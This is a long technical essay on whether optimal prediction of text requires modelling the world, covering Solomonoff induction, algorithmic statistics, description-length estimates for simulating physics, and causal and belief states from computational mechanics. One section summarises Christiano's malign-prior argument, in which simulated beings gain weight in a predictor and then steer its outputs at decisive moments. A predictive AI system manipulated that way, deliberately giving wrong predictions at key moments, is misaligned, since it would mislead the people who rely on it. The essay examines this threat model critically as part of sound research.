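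In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) study how fast Solomonoff induction converges. They prove that for some computable patterns, the sum of the normalized version's errors grows without limit, though very slowly. The sum of squared errors does have a limit, but the bound they prove for it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. They do not know whether a much smaller bound holds. For patterns that work like a classifier, in which a rule with a fixed time limit assigns a label to each input, they prove a bound that grows only polynomially.

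They give the example of a program that tells black-and-white films from color films. The rule is simple, but if the sequence alternates between films and labels, the K(μ) in Solomonoff's theorem must also include the complexity of whatever produces the films. The same applies to a law of physics in a library of novels. Even if the law takes only 100 bits to write down, the theorem bounds the errors by the complexity of the library's whole source, which includes the novelists.

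### The choice of machine and the missing algorithm

The invariance theorem limits how much K can change between two given machines, but it doesn't restrict which machine is chosen. For any source, there is a universal machine on which that source has a very short program. On another machine, the shortest program for the same source may be a million bits longer, which raises the bound on the summed squared errors by about 347,000. Sterkenburg reports that for any two of these universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

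No computer can run any of these predictors. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 why a computable predictor cannot have the same guarantee, and Sterkenburg gives a simplified version of his argument. For any computable predictor, one can calculate its probabilities for the next bit and choose a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. Repeating this produces a sequence on which the predictor loses at least one bit at every step. But the predictor's own program plus a few lines can generate the whole sequence, so M's total loss on it is finite.

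A language model with fixed weights and a fixed procedure for computing probabilities is such a predictor. The guarantee for M therefore does not carry over to it, or to anything else people can run. This does not mean that the model predicts human text badly, since human text is not built to defeat it.

### Splitting a description into structure and noise

M spreads its weight over many programs, so it does not identify any one of them as the model. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of the same theory, offers a way to do so. It applies the two-part code to a string x, but the first part describes a set S of strings that includes x, and the second picks out x from that set. The total length is

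K(S) + log₂(number of strings in S)

If this total is about equal to K(x), the two-part description is about as short as possible, and S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x. Among such sets, the one with the shortest description captures the structure of x, and the remaining information in x is noise.

Take a typical string of 1,000 bits that contains exactly 100 ones. The table gives approximate lengths, without the fixed cost of the programs:

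| Set S | Bits to describe S | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| All strings of 1,000 bits with 100 ones | 20 | 464 | 484 |
| The string x alone | 484 | 0 | 484 |

The first set does not capture a regularity in x. Describing x by the set that contains only x wastes no bits, but every accidental detail then counts as structure. The middle set specifies only the length and the number of ones, so the order of the bits counts as noise.

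This is a plausible account of what a model should keep, and it handles the lookup table well because it doesn't count memorized accidents as structure. But the structure in this example is a frequency, which either a biased coin or a ten-sided die with one marked face would produce. It is also the frequency in this particular sample, which may differ from the source's probability. A coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.11 could easily give 100 ones in 1,000 flips.

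With text, the structure part would include spelling rules and web-page formatting alongside any physics, with nothing to mark which parts concern the world. A true fact that appears only once in a corpus may end up in the noise, because including it in the structure part saves no bits. Conversely, the first million binary digits of π look random, but the whole string counts as structure because a short program can print it. The structure part can fairly be called a model of the source's regularities, but calling it a model of the source is too strong whenever different mechanisms produce the same regularities.

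*Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* proposes predicting with the single computable measure that best explains the data so far. The expected sum of squared errors stays bounded, as it does for M, and the sum also stays bounded on every individual sequence that is random in the strict sense above. This predictor uses one model, but that model is still a probability distribution over sequences.

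### Language models as approximations

The best-developed case that neural networks can approximate Solomonoff induction comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. The proof starts from training data drawn from many sources, each chosen with a certain probability. The data's overall distribution is then a mixture of the sources, and the optimal predictor under log loss gives exactly that mixture's conditional probabilities. If the sources are random programs on a universal machine, the mixture is M.

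Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 with limits on the length and running time of the programs. They proved that the resulting distribution converges to M as the limits grow. Most random programs print something trivial, but the researchers proved that they could favor more interesting programs without losing universality. A simple way of doing this raised the yield of useful programs 137-fold. Networks trained on the output did better on some other algorithmic tasks.

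The same work shows that matching the optimal algorithm on the training distribution guarantees little elsewhere. Networks trained on sequences of 256 symbols from a family of simple random sources almost perfectly matched the exact optimal algorithm, which works at any length. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, transformers failed badly, while LSTMs, an older type of network, got worse more gradually.

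The step from random programs to human text is an analogy. Genewein and colleagues suggest that text from the internet amounts to "a highly biased but approximately universal distribution", but no one has proved this. They grant that human data do not cover the outputs of all programs, that transformers cannot carry out every computation, and that some gap to the ideal will always remain. They also cite an experiment by Falck and colleagues in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that Bayesian predictors must satisfy.

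Another problem with their account of the gap is that it splits a network's loss into three terms that do not, in general, add up to it: the entropy of the source, the divergence of M from the source, and the divergence of the network from M. The sum fails because the last term averages over sequences from M, while the loss averages over sequences from the source. Text like ours makes up a tiny share of what random programs print, so a network could match M closely on average and still predict human text badly.

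Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove the connection for ordinary language models. They build a program that contains a language model and an arithmetic code for a text x. The program decodes x and then continues it. There is one such program for each random seed, and M̄(x) is the sum of their weights. M(x) includes the weights of all these programs, so M̄(x) is at most M(x). Lower training loss shortens the code and raises M̄(x).

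This part of the argument is sound, but it holds for any compressor. Replacing the language model with gzip gives another lower bound on M, and that bound also rises as the compressed file gets shorter. Wan and Mei also build the model's weights into the universal machine so that no program has to include them. For Chinchilla, this removes about 1.1 trillion bits from the length of every program.

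They then assume that M̄ predicts roughly as M does, but this step needed a proof. Suppose M(x) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and M(x1) is 2⁻¹⁰¹, so M gives the next 1 a probability of one half. M̄ could assign x and x1 the values 2⁻¹¹⁰ and 2⁻¹²⁰, both lower than M's, and give the same 1 a probability of about 0.001. The rest of their calculation shows that, after normalization, M̄ gives about the same predictions as the language model, which is unsurprising because they built M̄ from the language model's code lengths.

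Experiments can still show that networks favor simple patterns. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that small networks with random weights were more likely to compute functions that a standard compression method could shorten. He accepts this as evidence of a particular inductive bias, but sees little reason to link it to Solomonoff's predictor. He observes that any computable predictor, even one that gives every token the same probability, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and limit on computation.

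## Whether the shortest program that outputs human text simulates the physical world

In Solomonoff's mixture, the shortest program that fits the text so far has more weight than any other single program. One candidate simulates physics from the Big Bang through the formation of stars, planets and people, and prints what the people write at a particular place. If it is the shortest, the best description of human text contains the mechanism of the physical world.

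The main reason to expect the shortest program that outputs human text to simulate the physical world is that the laws of physics are short. Hutter (2010) estimates in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that ten pages of code, or about 160,000 bits, could simulate the standard model of particle physics together with gravity. Chemistry and biology need no extra code because they follow from the physics. He guesses that the shortest such program is a tenth as long. He admits that the combined theory is probably inconsistent and does not predict the outcomes of random events. By comparison, a novel of a million characters takes about a million bits at one bit per character.

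The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* applies this idea to predicting what one person types. A program could simulate the person, the Earth or the whole universe. The program that simulates the whole universe may be the shortest, because the universe's early state was much simpler than the present state of the Earth, which has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time, so simulating billions of years of history adds nothing to the program's length.

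### Why a part can be more complex than the whole

The program also has to locate the text within the universe it simulates, and specifying that location can take more bits than specifying the universe. A few lines of code can print all whole numbers in order, but specifying a typical 1,000-digit number takes about 3,322 bits. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, an intricate image generated by a very simple rule. Describing one small piece of the image requires both the rule and the piece's location. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark's point that a few equations specify all the perfect-fluid solutions of general relativity at once, while a typical single solution requires vast amounts of initial data.

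In Hutter's extreme example, the binary numbers written one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) form a string that contains every finite binary string, including every book and any finite record of our universe. A very short program can print this string. But specifying where a given record begins takes about as many bits as the record itself, and without that location the string can't be used to predict anything.

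He therefore requires a complete theory to consist of two programs, one that generates a universe and one that extracts an observer's data from it. The best theory is the pair with the smallest total length. An Earth-centered model of the planets describes their positions in the sky almost directly, so its second program is short. A Sun-centered model needs extra code to convert its positions into the view from Earth. When both models fit the data equally well, the Sun-centered one is better only if it shortens the first program by more than it lengthens the second.

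A direct model of human writing resembles the Earth-centered model of the solar system, and a simulation of physics resembles the Sun-centered one. A commenter on Arbital's page observed that the shortest program for *Romeo and Juliet* doesn't have to work by locating the play in a larger set. One therefore has to compare the total lengths of the two kinds of program, because the simplicity of the universe doesn't settle the question.

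### Adding up the bits

For theories that involve chance, Hutter adds the log loss of the data. Applied to a text, his formula becomes

length by simulation = laws + initial conditions + address + log₂(1/P(text))

The address includes the rule for reading characters off the simulated matter. P(text) is the probability, under the laws, that the place at that address contains exactly this text. It sums the probabilities of all the histories that would put the text there, so chance events that don't affect the text add nothing to the total. The alternative is a direct model of human writing, whose total is the length of its program plus its log loss.

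Hutter does not apply the formula to a corpus. The estimates in the rest of this subsection are rough, use some invented figures, and are meant only to show which terms matter.

Suppose the corpus is on a hard drive, and the program identifies the drive by a point in space and time. The observable universe, from the Big Bang to now, contains about 10²⁴⁵ cells that are one Planck length wide and last one Planck time, the scales at which physicists expect current theories to fail. Choosing one cell takes log₂(10²⁴⁵), or roughly 815 bits. Hutter's own method uses fewer bits. He numbers all stars by date of birth, which takes 75 bits for the Sun, and adds 3 bits for the planet and 33 for the person.

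The reading rule probably takes much more code. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* calls the step "pick out the typing" very complicated, since the program has to recognize certain patterns of matter as characters. The table allows 100,000 bytes for this step.

The chance events fall into two groups. Those in the first group, including the formation of the Earth and the origin of life, had to happen for any writing to exist at the address. Nobody knows how likely they were, but even if their combined probability was 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, specifying them would take only 3,322 bits.

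| Overhead of the simulation | Assumed length (bits) |
|---|---|
| Laws and a simple initial state | 160,000 |
| Address of one point | 815 |
| Rule for reading characters | 800,000 |
| Presence of any writing at the address | 3,322 |
| Total | about 964,000 |

The second group determines which text is there, and it takes far more bits to specify. If the form of a word takes 20 bits, a language with 100,000 words takes 2 million bits, about 2,500 times as many as the address. At 0.7 bits per character, the writers' choices in a corpus of ten trillion characters take 7 trillion bits.

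The program has to specify some arbitrary events only once, however often their effects appear in the text. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, gives the example of two newspaper dispensers in the same city. Their contents match because both came from the same earlier event, so describing both takes far fewer than twice the bits needed to describe one. He uses the term "frozen accidents" for arbitrary outcomes that later copies preserve, such as many details of a genome. The words of a language are also frozen accidents. After a thousand books in English, another one reveals little more about the vocabulary.

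The direct model needs these bits too, either to store the words in its program or to encode them when they first appear. Hutter notes that if data are sampled from a distribution P, then with high probability no code is more than a few bits shorter than log₂(1/P). So if the corpus is a typical sample of what a place with writing could contain, every good code needs about the same number of bits for the corpus's languages and its authors' choices.

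What remains is a fixed overhead of about a million bits for the simulation, against an extra loss for the direct model that grows with the corpus. Suppose the direct model learns the language as it goes, as in prequential coding, so that its program is short enough to ignore. The simulation becomes shorter when the extra loss exceeds a million bits:

| Extra loss of the direct model per character (bits) | Corpus length at which the simulation becomes shorter (characters) |
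|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 1 billion |
| 0.00001 | 100 billion |
| 0.0000001 | 10 trillion |

For a single novel of a million characters, the direct model is shorter unless it loses more than one bit per character relative to the simulation. To be shorter for ten trillion characters, it would have to come within a ten-millionth of a bit per character of the probabilities that physics implies. CMIX and NNCP, two of the strongest compressors on the Wikipedia file, differ by 0.02 bits per byte, which is far more than that margin. On these assumptions, a simulation gives a shorter description of a very large corpus than any kind of direct model people have built.

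A larger overhead changes the lengths in the table but not the pattern. If the reading rule took a billion bits, each corpus would have to be about a thousand times longer. A universal machine with a language model built in would shorten the direct model's program, but the model's extra loss would still grow with the corpus.

The shortest program could also be something between the two. It might simulate atoms but replace the theory of quarks with a list of nuclear masses, or it might model writers directly and use physics only for tide tables and eclipses. Such a program would need extra information to correct any predictions these shortcuts made worse, including predictions of papers about quarks. No one can rule out a shorter program of this kind. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) states more generally that a computable description length gives only an upper bound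 on Kolmogorov complexity, which may be arbitrarily loose for some objects.

### Quantum randomness and branching histories

In 1955 the RAND Corporation published a book of a million random digits generated from electronic noise. How much these digits add to the length of the shortest program that outputs human text depends on the nature of quantum randomness.

If the noise was truly random, every program that prints the book almost certainly needs about 3.3 million bits for the digits. Even a fully detailed simulation of the electronic device would not reduce that number. Most physicists regard quantum events as truly random, and Hutter says this adds "huge additive constants" to the length of otherwise elegant theories.

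In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. A short program could then generate all the branches without any randomness. But the branches contain different versions of the book, and selecting the branch with the right digits again takes 3.3 million bits, which now specify the branch instead of counting as log loss. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* raises a related objection to Tegmark's claim that reality as a whole may contain very little information. It asks whether physics deals with the information in the whole or in a single branch. A text comes from a single branch, so its description has to include the information that selects that branch.

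A program that computes many universes still needs this extra information. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, suggested in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* that computing all computable universes may take less information than computing ours alone. Hutter replies that specifying which of them is ours amounts to specifying the program for our universe, so the total description is slightly longer than that program alone.

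Putting the accidents into the laws does not help either. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers laws that steer the universe toward a particular outcome. Such a law could in principle produce the exact history of life on Earth, but stating it would take so much information that a method based on description length assigns it essentially no credence.

The remaining possibility is that quantum events only look random. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a universe that takes its noise from a short pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random although a fixed rule determines it. That universe's entire history has a short description, and so does every text in it. With the overhead assumed above, the complexity of the corpus would fall from 7 trillion bits to about a million.

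The shortest program would then almost certainly be a simulation, perhaps of some other universe. After enough text, Solomonoff's mixture would predict nearly every later token with near certainty. The entropy of English would therefore reflect the limits of what people and their compressors can predict, rather than a property of the source. Schmidhuber argues that quantum physics does not rule this out, but nobody has found such a generator.

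### Bennett on programs that skip the history

Even when an object has a simple origin, the shortest program for it may not follow its real history. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, shows this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change color step by step under a fixed rule. His automaton is reversible, so each state also determines the one before it.

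Suppose the row has a million cells and starts in a simple pattern. After a billion steps, a program can reproduce its state from the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps, and that number takes only 30 bits to write down. If the row runs for an extremely long time, it reaches equilibrium and its state looks random. The number of steps may be as large as 2^1,000,000, and writing down such a number typically takes about a million bits, as many as listing the color of every cell. A program that retraces the history is then no shorter than one that prints the state directly.

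Bennett makes this argument for states long after equilibrium, but human text comes from a much earlier stage. The Earth is far from equilibrium, and the age of the universe in Planck times takes only about 200 bits to write down. In Bennett's automaton, the shortest program for an early state does retrace the real history, so his reply doesn't refute the case that the shortest program for human text simulates the physical world. The same reasoning still applies to chance events. If identifying the real history takes as many bits as describing the object directly, as with RAND's digits, simulating that history doesn't make the program shorter.

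*Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* (2025) similarly adds up description lengths to reconstruct the past. Many earlier states may lead to the same observed state. A program can specify each candidate by the law governing the system, the number of steps, the observed state and the candidate's position in a list. Typical candidates become more complex as the number of steps grows, so if the true starting state was simple, it belongs to a small set of simple candidates. This lends some support to tracing text back to the early universe, provided the early universe was simple.

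Bennett also raises a problem for universes that last long after reaching equilibrium. Random fluctuations in them will eventually produce almost anything, including a working brain with false memories and libraries that nobody wrote. He argues that people in such a universe would have to assume, without evidence, that they live unusually early in its history. A program that locates a text by its date is shorter if it uses the early copy, because an early date takes few bits to specify, while a typical date in the distant future may take more bits than the text itself.

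Bennett calls the time needed to compute an object from a short description its *logical depth*. His formal definition in *Complexity in the Universe* uses the weights of all programs that output the object. A string is t steps deep with b bits of confidence if the programs that print it within t steps together have less than 2⁻ᵇ of the total weight. With b = 20, programs that fast have less than about a millionth of the weight.

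A long run of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it, and copying it out is fast. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reprints the summary of Bennett's 1988 paper on depth, which lists the human body and the digits of π as objects with "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history". Human text is probably deep too, because it depends on biological and cultural evolution.

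An old object can be shallow in Bennett's sense. A rock may contain isotopes that show how long ago it solidified, but it is still shallow if a computer can quickly calculate the effects of aging. A program can therefore reproduce a physical record without simulating every event behind it. Even if human text is deep, its shortest program could skip long stretches of uneventful history. But a shortcut usually needs extra code, so the shortest program may omit it and run more slowly.

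### Christiano on other simulated worlds

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argued that a short program for our data might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out his argument in detail:

1. A very short program can run a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. The essay considers Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. It guesses that the rule, a suitable starting pattern and an instruction for printing certain cells would take about 16 bytes, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for such universes.
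2. The beings work out that their universe has simple laws, and that a short program which runs it and prints certain cells has considerable weight in Solomonoff's mixture.
3. They simulate other universes to find out where someone uses the mixture to make important decisions. They then arrange the cells so that the program prints the data those people have observed.
4. The program gains weight as its predictions come true. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, the beings print whatever serves their own aims.

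The program needs no code for this plan, because the beings come up with it themselves. It may also need a shorter address than a simulation of our universe does, since the beings do the searching. But it needs just as many bits for the chance events in our data, because if quantum events are truly random, the beings can't calculate which outcomes occurred here and the program still has to specify them. Which program is shorter therefore depends on the overhead, and nobody knows which has less.

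One objection is that the simplest printing rules start with the first moments of the simulated universe, before the beings have evolved and can influence the output. Christiano answers that predicting a person's typing from our universe also requires a complicated rule that starts at a particular time. Another difficulty is that printing leaves no trace inside the simulated universe, so the beings can't observe which cells are printed. Christiano suggests that they could write the same message in many likely places.

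In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the author now takes the argument more seriously because Solomonoff induction doesn't allow for the predictor being part of the world it predicts. The author still has "many reservations".

If our world is computable, Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error that such beings can cause but not when it occurs, and they would cause it at the moments that matter most to them. Their program would contain a model of our world inside its model of theirs. The shortest program could therefore contain an accurate simulation of our world and still output predictions about it that these beings have deliberately made wrong.

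### What would follow for a real predictor

Suppose the shortest program for human text does simulate our physical world. If quantum events are truly random, it simulates the possible histories rather than only the one that happened, and weights them by their probabilities and by how well they fit the text so far. It has the mechanism of the world but represents the current state as a probability distribution, so it would be uncertain about any fact that the text leaves open, such as the number of trees in a forest that no one has written about.

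A trained network does not have to resemble this program, because other programs can compute the same probabilities in different ways. Training does not search for a 160,000-bit program that simulates billions of years before it outputs its first word.

If human text is deep, a fast predictor probably has to differ from the shortest program. Bennett's definition implies that any program that produces a deep object quickly is longer than the shortest one, because it contains what he calls "ad-hoc assumptions". A network that does a limited amount of computation for each token would have to store many results that the simulation derives. Similarly, a tide table for one harbor lists the right heights without simulating the Moon, but it can't be used to calculate the tides in another harbor, or what they would be if the Moon were closer.

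## Sufficient statistics: what an optimal predictor has to keep track of

The arguments from compression and Solomonoff induction depend on short programs, while the argument from sufficient statistics concerns memory. An optimal predictor must retain all the information in past tokens that helps predict future ones, regardless of how it works or how long its program is. The theorem behind this argument is the strongest form of the claim that prediction requires structure.

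The theorem belongs to computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces the theory to methods for detecting chaos in turbulent fluids, and the earliest work listed in *Tools for network dynamics* is a 1989 paper by James Crutchfield and Karl Young. Shai, Marzen and colleagues apply the theory to language models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They quote Sutskever's remark about understanding the underlying reality, call the intuition "natural, but not formal", and use computational mechanics to make it precise.

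### Causal states

A statistic is any function of the past, such as the last token or the number of tokens so far. In *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, Shalizi and Shalizi call a statistic sufficient if it keeps all the information the past contains about the future. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can calculate it from every other sufficient statistic, which means it keeps no unnecessary information.

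A minimal sufficient statistic groups together all pasts that give the same probability distribution over everything that could follow. These groups are the *causal states* of the process. Once a predictor has the causal state, no other detail of the past can improve its predictions.

*Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) describes the Even Process, which outputs 0s and 1s so that every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. In its simplest version, 0 and 1 are equally likely after an even number of 1s since the last 0. After an odd number, the next token must be 1. The process therefore has two causal states, even and odd. An optimal predictor can store this parity in one bit and ignore both the exact length of the current run and everything before the last 0. A fixed window of recent tokens is not always enough to determine the parity.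 If the window covers ten tokens and all of them are 1s, the run may have started earlier, so its length so far could be even or odd.

The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, form the *epsilon-machine* of the process. From a given causal state, each token leads to exactly one next causal state, a property that *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls *unifilarity*. This holds because two pasts in the same causal state give every future the same probability. If the same token followed both and their futures then differed in probability, the original pasts would already have differed in the probability of some future that begins with that token.

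### The theorem and its proof

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, compared the causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into states. Let R be the state to which a predictor assigns the past, S the causal state, and F the next L tokens. H(F | R) is the average uncertainty about F, in bits, that remains for someone who knows R. They proved three results:

1. For every predictor and every L, H(F | R) ≥ H(F | S), so no other states predict better than the causal states.
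2. If the two sides are equal for every L, each of the predictor's states lies within a single causal state, apart from pasts with a combined probability of zero. The predictor's states are then a *refinement* of the causal states.
3. Among all states that predict this well, the causal states have the lowest entropy. Any others with the same entropy are the causal states under different names, again apart from pasts with probability zero.

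The first result holds because R is a function of the past, so it can't contain more information about the future than the whole past does. The causal state contains as much information about the future as the whole past by construction.

The second depends on what happens when a predictor merges two causal states. Suppose the next token is 1 with probability 0.9 in one causal state and 0.5 in another, and the two states are equally common. A predictor that separates them has an average uncertainty of 0.734 bits. A predictor that merges them does best by giving 1 a probability of 0.7, which raises the uncertainty to 0.881 bits. The entropy of an average of distributions always exceeds the average of their entropies unless the distributions are identical. Any predictor that merges causal states therefore has a higher expected loss than necessary on some future token.

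The third follows from the second. If each of the predictor's states lies within one causal state, the causal state is a function of the predictor's state, and a function of a quantity never has more entropy than the quantity.

The entropy of the causal states, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call the *statistical complexity* of the process, measures how much memory optimal prediction needs on average. It can be much larger than the resulting reduction in uncertainty about the future. For example, if a source repeats its last token, 0 or 1, with probability 3/4 and otherwise switches, an optimal predictor must remember that token. This takes one bit of memory but reduces uncertainty about the entire future by only 0.189 bits.

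The proof assumes a process with an infinite past whose statistics stay the same over time. Texts have a first token, but finite prefixes can also be grouped, with two prefixes belonging together if every continuation has the same probability after both. The argument about merging still applies, except to prefixes that never occur, which a minimal optimal predictor can assign to any state.

Grouping pasts by the probabilities of their continuations can separate pasts that have the same possible continuations. Travers and Crutchfield describe a source that alternates between flipping two coins with different biases. Every sequence is possible, so all pasts have the same possible continuations, but they fall into two causal states depending on which coin is next.

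### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a machine with internal states that an observer can't see. At each step it outputs a token and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Tₓ(i, j) is the probability that a machine in state i outputs token x and moves to state j.

An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can keep a *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Let b(i) be the observer's current probability for state i. After token x, the new probability of state j is

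b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Tₓ(i, j) / P(x)

P(x), the probability that the observer gave to x, is the sum of b(i) Tₓ(i, k) over all i and k. The update formula is Bayes' rule applied one token at a time. The belief state determines the probability of every future, so it is a sufficient statistic.

Shai and colleagues illustrate it with the Zero-One-Random process, whose output repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. The process has three hidden states. The zero state outputs 0 and moves to the one state. The one state outputs 1 and moves to the random state. The random state outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves to the zero state. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the pattern gives each state a probability of 1/3.

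Suppose the first token is 0. It could have come from the zero state, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, in which case the machine is now in the one state. Or it could have come from the random state, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, in which case the machine is now in the zero state. Dividing each probability by their total, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 for the one state and 1/3 for the zero state.

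If the second token is 1, the machine can't have been in the zero state. It must have been in the one state, so an observer who has seen 01 knows that it is now in the random state.

The first token could instead be a 1, emitted from the one state with probability 1/3 or from the random state with probability 1/6. After seeing it, the observer assigns probability 2/3 to the machine now being in the random state and 1/3 to the zero state. The next token could be a 0 emitted from the zero state, with probability 1/3 × 1, or from the random state, with probability 2/3 × 1/2. Both equal 1/3, so after the sequence 10 the machine is equally likely to be in the one state or the zero state.

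| Prefix | Belief in the zero, one and random states | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start, after 01, and after 10, although the three belief states are different. But the second token is always 0 after 01, while after 10 it is 0 only a quarter of the time.

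The observer knows the hidden state after any two tokens except 10, and after 10 a third token reveals it. From then on, the observer knows the state and moves among the three certain beliefs. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) distinguishes such *recurrent* states from *transient* ones, which a machine may pass through but never returns to. The Zero-One-Random process has three recurrent belief states and four transient ones. An optimal predictor of text from this process has to distinguish all seven, even though the process has only three hidden states.

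### From the next token to the whole future

The theorem concerns predictions of all lengths, whereas language models train on the next token. Merging 01 with 10 doesn't worsen the prediction of the next token, but a predictor that doesn't retain which of the two it saw will predict the token after that less accurately. If the next token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so merging adds a full bit of loss. If the next token is 1, merging adds 0.311 bits on average. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average added loss is 0.656 bits.

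Shalizi and Shalizi state that a statistic is sufficient for the whole future if it gives optimal predictions of the next token and if its next value can be computed from its current value and the new token alone. From the current value, one can calculate the probabilities of the next token, the updated value after each possible token, and then the probabilities of the token after that. Repeating these steps and applying the chain rule gives the probability of every continuation.

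A recurrent network can access earlier text only through a fixed-size set of numbers that it carries from one token to the next. If it predicts the next token optimally at every position, those numbers must distinguish any two prefixes that belong to different causal states.

The number of different next-token predictions can be far smaller than the number of causal states. Travers and Crutchfield cite processes with infinitely many causal states whose next-token probabilities take only finitely many values. A recurrent network could output only a few different predictions on such a process and still need unlimited memory to choose the right one each time.

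A transformer differs because it can read all the tokens in its context at every step. After 10, it can give 0 and 1 equal probability without distinguishing 10 from 01 anywhere in the computation for that prediction. When the next token arrives, it can reread the sequence and work out the state then. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They hypothesize that all the information needed to predict the entire future is present across the layers at each position, though not necessarily in any one layer. They tested this by probing trained networks for belief states.

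Even for a recurrent network, the theorem doesn't determine what form the information takes. The complete list of tokens so far is a sufficient statistic, because each prefix belongs to a single causal state. A network that stored every token and looked up its predictions in a giant table would satisfy the theorem, since log loss doesn't penalize extra memory. Such a network doesn't have to contain a state record in Li and colleagues' sense.

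A network can have a sufficient representation and still predict badly. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* splits the avoidable part of the log loss into two terms: the information about the next token that the network's internal representation has lost, and the error of the prediction head, the final part that turns the representation into probabilities. Both terms must be zero for an optimal predictor. In the Zero-One-Random example, the 0.656 bits are entirely lost information, which no prediction head could recover. If a network instead retained the belief state but miscalculated the probabilities, all of its avoidable loss would come from the prediction head.

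### Why predicting can take more states than generating

Shai and colleagues stress that prediction is harder than generation, because a predictor must infer the hidden state even when it fully knows how the process works. An extreme case is the simple nonunifilar source, a machine with only two hidden states. The following story describes the version in which the options at each choice are equally likely.

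A factory machine has a part that is either sound or worn. Every evening, a clerk writes 1 if the part ran all day, or 0 if it broke and a mechanic replaced it. A sound part never breaks, but each day it has a one-half chance of becoming worn by evening. A worn part has a one-half chance of breaking each day. A replacement is always sound.

After a 0, a reader of the log knows that the part is sound. Suppose n 1s follow. The part could have stayed sound throughout, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ. Or it could have become worn on any one of the n days and then survived the remaining days, and each of these n possibilities also has probability (1/2)ⁿ. The odds are therefore n to 1 that the part is worn, so the probability that it is worn is n/(n + 1), which agrees with the formula in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017).

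| 1s since the last 0 | Probability that the part is worn | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 100/101 | 0.495 |

The prediction differs for every n, so the process has infinitely many causal states. An optimal predictor has to count the 1s since the last 0, with no upper limit. The two hidden states have an entropy of 1 bit, but the causal states have an entropy of about 2.71 bits, a figure that *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) also gives.

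The extra states arise because the machine isn't unifilar, meaning that the current state and the token don't always determine the next state. When a sound part runs all day, the token is 1 whether or not the part became worn. Travers and Crutchfield show that if a finite machine is unifilar and no two of its states give the same probabilities for future tokens, the observer's uncertainty about the state almost always shrinks exponentially as tokens arrive. In the factory, the observer knows the state after each 0 but becomes uncertain again after the next 1.

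Some sources are harder still because they have infinitely many causal states. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) discusses the mess3 process, which has three hidden states but uncountably many causal states, too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. It adds that processes usually have infinitely many causal states when the machine that generates them is not unifilar.

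A predictor can be nearly optimal without infinitely many states. Suppose a predictor of the factory log treats every run longer than ten as a run of ten. Its count is wrong on about 0.3 percent of days, and on those days its predicted probability is off by less than 0.05. This raises its average loss by less than 0.00002 bits per token. Eleven states are therefore almost as good as infinitely many, and a network can reach near-minimum loss on this log without learning to count beyond ten.

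### Mechanisms that no prediction can tell apart

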